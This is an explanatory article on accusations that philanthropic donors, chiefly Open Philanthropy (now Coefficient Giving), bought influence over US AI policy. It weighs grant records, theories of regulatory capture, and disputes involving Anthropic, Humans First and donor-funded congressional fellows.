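# Charges that philanthropic donors bought influence over AI policy

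## Who are the donors, what did they fund, and what is capture?

Since 2023, journalists, academics, investors and AI executives have accused a small group of philanthropic donors of buying influence over AI policy, chiefly in the United States. The donors paid for think tanks, university centres, advocacy groups, journalism and the salaries of policy advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Much of this work concerns existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Critics call the outcome regulatory capture, in which the influence of a regulated industry or other narrow group leads rules or regulators to serve that group at the public's expense. Most of the accusations concern the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

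### Who recommends a grant and who pays it

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who later started the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter. They give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff of its own. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, Tuna said that when the couple began to think about giving, most people told them to follow their passions, which did not get them very far. So they joined with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate project that would research causes and recommend grants, at first to them and later to other donors. The project started in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and later became Open Philanthropy (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

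A grant therefore passes through two organisations. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate a possible grantee and recommend an amount, and Good Ventures usually pays it. This is why many grant pages use "recommended" where newspapers write "gave", and why tax filings list a payer other than Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of such filings, lists Good Ventures as the payer of $39.3 million to the think tank RAND in 2023 and 2024. Other donors have begun to use the same staff. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that they supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025.

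The legal separation matters little for questions of influence, since Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and co-founded it with Moskovitz. Who inside this arrangement wanted to fund AI work matters more. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her heart was in global health for most of those years, and that she did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI until she had watched the technology advance. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, was sceptical too. If their accounts are right, the push came from staff whom the donors trusted, not from a billionaire imposing a private obsession on his employees. The donors still chose the staff and approved the direction.

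### Effective altruism, and why it led to AI

Those staff, like the founders, were mostly sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and many of its early followers gave to global health, where a donor can compare charities by what each spends to save a life. Comparing causes is harder, and the usual method is to look for problems that are important, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning more money or effort would make some difference. Tuna still describes this as Coefficient Giving's method.

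AI scored high on the first two tests if one accepted an argument from expected value, which weights the size of an outcome by its probability. In an invented example, a grant with one chance in a million of preventing the deaths of eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives by this measure, so even a large grant could be good value. Berger described the reasoning of ten years ago to Smith in nearly these terms, as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Hardly any philanthropists were working on the problem, so an extra dollar might go far. Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety in 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

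The weak point in such a calculation is the probability, which nobody could measure in 2015 and the donors had to guess. Berger concedes in Coefficient Giving's letter that the early grants felt highly speculative. Progress in AI since then has made the guess look much better than it did to outsiders at the time, at least about how fast the technology would move, but it doesn't show whether the policies the grantees favour are right.

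Berger told Smith that the movement's name carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff now come from outside the movement. But Coefficient Giving still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave through the FTX Future Fund. It opened in early 2022, pledged more than $100 million within months, part of it for AI safety, and closed when FTX went bankrupt that November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It has distributed $141 million since 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, but Longterm Wiki is an aggregator and its figure is a rough guide at best. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which makes grants and runs its own campaigns. It organised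 the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. These donors know one another and have often supported the same groups, but their money is separate, and evidence about one of them is not evidence about the rest.

### The grants that critics cite

Most of the dollar figures in the debate spread from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had published a page for each of the grants behind these figures, so they are easy to check.

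| Grantee and year | Figure in the debate | Amount on the grant pages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | $30 million over three years |
| CSET, 2019 | $55 million | $55 million over five years |
| CSET, 2021 | $42 million | $38.92 million in August, after $8 million in January |
| First Horizon cohort, 2022 | nearly $3 million | $2,869,940 |
| Center for AI Safety, 2022 | $5.2 million | $5.16 million |
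| RAND, 2023 | over $15 million | $5.5 million in April and $10.5 million in October, plus $14 million for biosecurity |

The figures hold up well, and where they are off they mostly understate the money.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and national security. The $42 million figure comes from CSET, which announced that its main funder had agreed to increase its grant by that amount, bringing its total funding from 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy listed the August 2021 grant as $38.92 million, and neither organisation explained the difference of about $3 million. Politico left out the $8 million grant from January 2021, which brings the total for the three grants to $101.9 million.

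Open Philanthropy publicly stated its wish to influence policy from the first of these grants. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it wrote that it wanted to inform policies that could affect long-term outcomes, and that it thought national security officials were too preoccupied with technological superiority. It also listed its worries, including that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring on premature, harmful regulation. That worry is hard to reconcile with the idea that the donors set out in 2019 to buy strict rules.

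The page also shows how much weight Open Philanthropy placed on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy praised him as unusually attentive to risks from new technology and as broadly sharing its interest in doing as much good as possible. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the Biden White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy renewed the grant anyway. When Matheny later took over RAND, Open Philanthropy made large gifts there to be spent at his discretion. A funder who works this way has influence through a selection effect, by choosing whom to fund, and need not tell anyone what to write.

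Politico understated RAND's total the most, through no fault of its own. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* confirms the $5.5 million gift of April 2023. Politico described it as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of Open Philanthropy's whole AI programme. Matheny put the money into a training scheme for technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Politico reported a biosecurity gift of $10 million, and tax filings show a payment of that size in 2023, but Open Philanthropy later listed the gift as $14 million, so it probably added to it. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million, given in the month Politico's article appeared. RAND's total for 2023 is therefore $26 million, even if the biosecurity gift is counted as $10 million.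 Smaller gifts continued through 2024 and 2025, and in September 2025 RAND received $10 million over three years to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of its fellows, who work as policy advisers in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. The "first Horizon cohort" got that name later. In January 2022 the scheme was still named after Open Philanthropy, which paid the fellows directly, along with some of their host organisations. The sum covered 15 people working on AI or biosecurity. Two went to the Senate, three to federal departments and agencies, and ten to think tanks and similar groups such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment.

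The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, is best known for its one-sentence statement of May 2023, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy gave the group at least four grants totalling about $12.5 million, including $5.16 million through *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. The last, in October 2023, was an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operating costs as Open Philanthropy withdrew. Accounts that present the centre as an ongoing part of Open Philanthropy's network tend to omit this withdrawal.

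The OpenAI grant differs from the others because OpenAI, then a nonprofit, builds AI rather than advising governments. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. One reason it gave for getting close to such a company was the chance to help shape policy discussions if transformative AI looked near. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested.

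### The scale in 2026

These sums look modest beside the current rate of giving. Smith reports that the organisation has given away about $7 billion across all its causes, which include malaria, lead poisoning and the treatment of farm animals, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 alone. A growing share goes to AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and, on current plans, will exceed $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Commitments can run over several years, so they are not exactly comparable with yearly giving, but AI may now account for roughly half of the total.

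The biggest recent grants went to technical research. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be untrustworthy, received $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for the laboratory's next two years. Resolution, a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI alignment, announced a $160 million grant in July 2026. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of that is firm, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

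None of this pays for lobbying, and the billion dollars is not a policy budget, but research and policy are connected. Berger told Smith that regulators could later hire the kind of experts philanthropy supports today. Tuna said the AI programme's aims include journalism that informs the public, think tanks that work on policy responses, and a supply of trained people for government, civil society and universities. A hostile critic would draw up much the same list, and would disagree with the donors mainly about how to describe what the money bought.

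### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler. His article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) rejected the assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and argued that industries generally seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, and the industry provides votes and money in return. The industry tends to win because each firm has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public loses too little to make it worth finding out. In AI policy, the obvious candidate for such a favour is a licensing rule that requires companies to get government permission to develop or release advanced AI, because established companies could comply more easily than newcomers.

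Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars had far too often made an inference that Stigler's account encouraged, that an industry that gained from a rule must have bought it. They define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the intent and action of the industry itself. To prove it, an accuser has to give a defensible account of what the public interest required and show that policy shifted away from it towards the special interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, and weak when the rules still do some good but less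 than they should.

Part of this proof is easy to establish against the donors. The grants are the action, and the CSET and OpenAI grant pages state an intent to influence how people in power think about AI. But an intent to influence policy doesn't establish an intent to turn it against the public, and no grant page can show that the money changed a law or regulation. Both claims need other evidence.

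The classic definition of capture concerns a regulated industry, and a foundation is not one. Good Ventures sells no AI, so AI rules do not bind it, and it gains nothing when a licensing scheme keeps out a start-up unless it or its founders own part of a company that the scheme protects. Apart from any such holdings, the donors' "interest" is a set of beliefs about what AI might do. The capture charge against them is therefore broader than Stigler's, since it is that funding has bent AI policy, or the people who advise on it, towards the funder's interest or creed. The charge is coherent, but environmental groups, churches and trade unions also try to move policy towards their creeds, and if every such success is capture, the word means little. The requirement to show harm to the public interest distinguishes capture from ordinary advocacy.

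One kind of capture, cultural capture, does fit a foundation fairly well. The law professor James Kwak describes it in the Carpenter and Moss volume: regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, respect their standing or move in the same circles. This can happen without bribery or bad faith.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry gains influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what officials treat as the problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status, and seven mentioned media capture. These counts come from a small sample and show which channels experts think of, not how far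 any channel has moved a policy.

The interviews were about AI companies, and not every channel of influence applies to donors. A company can manage information because it knows things about its own systems that officials do not, and foundations mostly lack that advantage. But agenda-setting and the capture of research and media require little more than money and patience, and the donors funded think tanks, university centres and journalism. The experts interviewed worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. The last is closest to what the critics in Politico feared from Open Philanthropy, that Congress would focus on extinction and neglect the harms AI was already doing.

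## What exactly are the donors accused of?

Both people who want much stricter AI laws and people who want hardly any accuse the donors of capture. The two groups often cite the same donors and grants but disagree about what the money did and who gained from it. Conservatives have added a complaint about party politics and, since early 2026, another about campaign groups that conceal their backers.

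### Crowding out present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, care most about harms that AI already causes, including bias, misinformation, weaker privacy and threats to copyright. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that both feared the donors' focus on existential risk would draw Congress's attention away from these harms.

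The argument depends on legislators having little attention to give. Venkatasubramanian described a sense that Congress gets one chance to act on a technology and then moves on. If so, the donors only need talk of extinction to fill the hearings, and don't have to persuade anyone that biased algorithms are harmless. A spokesman for RAND answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is reasonable for analysts, but it doesn't address the complaint about Congress's limited attention.

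Raji also thought the donors' favoured rules would help the biggest companies. She argued that licensing would entrench them because only a few firms could cope with it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies rich enough to build them, not smaller developers. The effect depends largely on how the rules are drafted. A licence required only for the largest models would spare most start-ups, but it would still hinder any that tried to catch up with OpenAI.

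Civil-rights and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, but Raji considered them outmatched by a network with more money and a single ideology.

Some later critics worry less about distraction than that effective altruists are too close to AI companies, and have too much in common with them, to be a good check on them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement's ties to AI companies leave it unable to restrain them, and that it is too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, warns that Anthropic's stock-market listing will bring the movement many billions of dollars more.

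### Baptists and bootleggers

Investors instead argue that fear of AI helps large companies win rules that shut out their rivals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in June 2023, using an idea from the economics of regulation.

As a government economist, Bruce Yandle expected companies to oppose costly rules, but he found that some were afraid of losing them. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the legal shops were shut.

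Yandle explained the mechanism more fully in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). Baptists make a public moral case that gives politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers work less visibly and pass some of their expected profits to the politicians. Yandle thought that neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone to produce a lasting rule of this kind. Once the rule is in force, the Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to.

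He added that the details of a rule show who stands to gain. Bootleggers support a ban on Sunday sales because it reduces their competition, but they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. Similarly, the US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because their cleaner western competitors lost their advantage. Yandle's warning signs include stricter standards for new firms and exemptions for existing ones.

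In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called people who sincerely fear AI the "Baptists". The "bootleggers" were AI company chiefs who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He expected the bootleggers to win, just as he believed the big banks had won when Congress tightened financial regulation in 2010. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a plausible bootlegger because he had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI.

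Andreessen implicated the donors indirectly when he wrote in the essay that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. He named no donor, but his links in that passage include a grant announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk.

This step stretches Yandle's model considerably. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, while a researcher on a grant gets paid whether or not Congress acts, and the donor loses money by paying for the grant. As with Stigler's theory, the model fits a donor only if the donor has a stake in a company that the rule protects. The suspicion also applies to Andreessen, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies that new rules might burden. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*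 that the firm later helped supply the more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation. They write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Andreessen conceded that identifying people's motives was not enough, and that both groups' arguments deserved an answer on their merits.

In December 2024 he made a more serious allegation. He said on a podcast that the Biden administration did not intend to let AI start-ups exist, and that it had warned his team not to fund them because it planned to restrict the technology to a few large companies (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). If officials did plan this, it would be much better evidence of capture than anyone's salary. But this is his own account, and it concerns the government, not the donors.

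Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, makes a narrower complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He objects to big companies that call AI dangerous in order to block open-source rivals, and to campaigners who test messages on the public and use whichever one turns people against AI.

### Sacks, Anthropic and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

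David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made the investors' version of the accusation while he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

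Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In June 2023 he had opposed licensing, the rule that best fits the bootlegger story, because it looked like "picking winners".

Others joined in, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his venture firm had invested in it.

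Anthropic's chief executive replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said that Anthropic preferred a single national standard but could not wait for Congress, so it had backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic customers, so harming them made no sense for the company.

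The point about customers is the weaker part of the reply, because Anthropic could want more start-ups to build products on its models and fewer to train competing ones. The exemption is a better answer because it covers both kinds of start-up. SB 53 burdens large established companies more than newcomers, the reverse of the pattern Yandle told readers to look for.

Part of Sacks's wider complaint still holds. An exemption in one law doesn't show that start-ups could cope with different rules in many states, and Amodei confirmed in his statement that Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But the Senate rejected that ban by 99 votes to 1, so it is hard to hold one company principally responsible for its defeat.

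In November Sacks turned from accusing a company to accusing the philanthropists. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She concludes that the movement is top-down, not grassroots.

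Her total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research, so Sacks was wrong to treat it as a publicity budget. His other evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of the grants. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the grants, or compare the United States with similar countries where the donors spent little.

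Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization supported nonpartisan work and saw enormous potential benefits in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the stronger objection that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors stressed. That was a good point in 2025, but it is weaker now. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 a Politico poll had found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving loud warnings by then, so the poll can't show how much of the fear came from philanthropy.

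### A partisan network

Many conservatives object mainly that the donors and their allies belong to the other party. Forlini reports that Trump officials took up this theme together in September 2026. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the effective altruism movement of trying to strong-arm the military. In a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's online meeting place, 70% of members leaned left. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* counts political giving by a group of donors, which it centres on Moskovitz, and reports that 99.8% went to Democrats.

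The most developed version of the accusation is about speech. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission safety evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who report them, and public fear strengthens demands to give evaluators more power. The foundation compares this with the rise of experts on online disinformation, whom it accuses of censoring conservatives. People increasingly get their information from AI systems, so whoever defines a "safe" system may also decide what they can read.

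That concern deserves an answer no matter who pays the evaluators, but the foundation's first example has little to do with the donors. In 2021 Aviv Ovadya, an adviser on technology and democracy, suggested ways to limit the reach of Donald Trump's Facebook posts, and two years later he advised an OpenAI grant programme on public participation in AI rules. The foundation links him to OpenAI, the German Marshall Fund and a journal of the National Endowment for Democracy, which receives federal money, but not to Open Philanthropy.

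Other writers describe a coordinated campaign. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a premeditated effort by political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups to build support for a government-imposed slowdown. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, claims that Anthropic's allies are behind supposedly independent warnings. Some critics also claim that such warnings help the company's share price.

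There is little doubt about the donors' politics, but a Democrat can fund a think tank that advises both parties, and concern about AI doesn't follow party lines. In a 2025 Pew survey, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, co-wrote the licensing framework that worried Raji in 2023. To show that the network has partisan effects, critics would need to identify grants or policies that helped one party at the other's expense.

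### Humans First

Humans First is a campaign group that tries to build a popular movement against the power of AI companies. In March 2026 the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called it a fake and a "censorship vehicle". His article in The Dossier, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated the group in California without advertising where they worked. He also pointed to the centre's grants from Moskovitz's grantmaker. Schachtel argued that effective altruists could not win over conservatives under their own name, so they had recruited Joe Allen, a correspondent on Steve Bannon's "War Room" podcast, to make the group look home-grown.

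Sacks shared the article in a post with more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called it "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The group's organisers confirmed part of the story. Jeremy Ornstein told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First and given it a start-up loan, which the group would repay from individual donations. Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a front man and said nobody could tell him what to say. The centre denied that effective altruism was secretly using it to seed the group, and wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better".

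Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* (2026) gives more of the group's history. Allen told Transformer that in the summer of 2025 he began discussing such a group with Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the centre. Zhang and Agarwal incorporated it in January 2026, and it launched in March with separate organisers for the left and the right. In April it became a purely conservative group, partly because of the attacks. Its new chair was Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. Allen left over the split. By August the group had not repaid the loan. Kremer would not say how large the loan was, and the group didn't answer a question about other funders. Kremer said she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier.

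Schachtel was therefore right about who created the group and that it could have been more open. Transformer has an interest in the dispute because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but its article supports him on both points. The article also identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action and groups his criticism with that of "accelerationists", people who want AI to develop with as few restrictions as possible.

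The evidence against Moskovitz is much weaker. Open Philanthropy's last known grant to the centre was the exit grant of October 2023, more than two years before Zhang and Agarwal incorporated Humans First. Old grants may have left the centre with more money to lend, but nobody has produced evidence that Coefficient Giving chose, paid for or knew about the project.

Schachtel's censorship charge is even weaker. He quotes no proposal from Humans First that would restrict what AI systems may say, and the group's main campaign at the time asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors. He also says the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Bannon and the union federation AFL-CIO both signed, came out of gatherings arranged by the Future of Life Institute. But the institute announced the declaration and described the workshops behind it on its own website, so it was not hiding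 its part in the declaration (Hardin, 2026).

### Five claims inside the charge

All these critics combine several claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The donors placed people who shaped rules | A donor-funded adviser changed a bill or regulation in a way the office would not otherwise have chosen | A donor-funded adviser worked in the office |
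| The donors gain financially | A rule they promote raises the value of something they own and will keep | A grantee and an AI company favour the same rule |
| Grantees' views follow the money | Grantees change position after a grant, or avoid criticising the donor | Donor and grantee agree |
| The funding was hidden | Officials or the public could not find out who paid | Few people had heard of the donor |
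| The sums are unusually large | They exceed what companies and other interests spend on the same policies | The total sounds enormous |

Any of these charges can be true while the others are false. Open Philanthropy published its grant to CSET, so that funding was not hidden, but this doesn't show whether CSET's researchers feel free to disagree with their funder. Moskovitz could lose every dollar he put into Anthropic and still have shaped a law through the advisers he paid for. Agreement between donor and grantee is especially weak evidence that money changed anyone's mind, because they would also agree if the donor had chosen a grantee who already shared the donor's views.

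The critics' accusations also depend on different facts. Andreessen's "bootleggers" must profit, since otherwise they would be what he calls "Baptists", or sincere believers. Raji's crowding-out argument holds even if every donor is sincere and loses money, as long as the grants changed what Congress spent its time on. Schachtel's case against Humans First depends on concealment. If the group's website had named the centre and the loan from the start, only a complaint about the group's aims would remain.

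### Too weak or too strong

Raji and Andreessen both think that licensing would protect the largest AI companies from competition. But Raji fears that Congress will neglect the harms those companies' products already cause, while Andreessen fears that it will burden companies with rules they don't need. A ban on biased hiring software would partly address Raji's complaint but would probably make Andreessen's worse.

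The same split appeared in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for a pause in development. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusted the executives but accepted that the technology was dangerous. It demanded strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done. Forlini reports that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

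The critics also disagree about effective altruists. Wang says they are organising a slowdown of the AI industry, while Williams thinks they are too close to the industry to stop it. Conservatives who treat the donors' support for left-leaning causes as proof of partisanship have also treated Humans First's conservative recruits as proof that the donors are disguising it. If grants to the left and help for the right both count as evidence for the accusation, the pattern of funding can't be used to test it.

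These contradictions don't clear the donors. Congress could pass a law that burdens developers of the most advanced models and does nothing about biased hiring software, which would give both Sacks and Raji grounds for complaint. But a critic who says the money distorted policy has to say whether it made the rules too strict or too weak, and evidence that it made them too strict would count against critics who expected it to make them too weak.

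## Did donor-funded staff write AI policy?

Critics who say that donor-funded staff shaped AI policy may mean any of three things. The staff may have had access, meaning that they worked where officials make decisions. They may have drafted text that those officials used. Or their work may have changed the outcome, so that a law or regulation differs from what officials would have adopted anyway. Capture requires a changed outcome, which is by far the hardest of the three to establish, and getting officials' attention is weak evidence of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal regulations in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text.

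The Horizon Institute's fellows had access to Congress. Researchers at RAND went further and supplied text to the White House.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, got the idea for a fellowship while recruiting staff for CSET in 2019. He kept meeting people who understood AI well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship for such people because he had no nonprofit and had never run one. The plan was always to move the fellowship into an independent organisation with several funders.

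Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time training in how government works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks about what each side needs. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full-time for one or two years. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates. Zwetsloot said higher pay might attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. Early projects included checking AI tools for fairness and studying Russian biotechnology.

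According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had long run a similar scheme before Horizon started its own. Open Philanthropy noted in its call for the first applicants that 100 offices had been interested in the association's 30 congressional fellows in 2019. The best argument for such fellowships is that Congress has far too few people who understand AI. That shortage also means a donor who offers free experts can get them into important offices fairly cheaply.

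### What the fellows did in Congress

By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for several of the most influential senators on AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for that legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting an AI licensing plan with Josh Hawley. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

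Brendan Bordelon reported in his Politico investigation that fellows in Congress appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. He cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation and educating members of Congress among the fellows' duties. He also had photographs of two fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices, at a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press. This is good evidence that fellows had access but weak evidence that they drafted bills, since a job description shows what a fellow might do and a photograph only shows who was in the room.

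Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said his biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law mainly about semiconductor manufacturing and research. The aide added that the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. Rounds's office did not respond.

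Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, only that the senator made his own decisions. This gap in the record matters because licensing was the rule that critics feared most. But even if the fellow did help, Sam Altman was a far more prominent advocate of the idea, and nobody has shown that Blumenthal would have proposed something else without the fellow.

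Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows wrote. He thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their backers could gain. He called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to insert "its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, so the conflict-of-interest charge depends on how much its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic matter.

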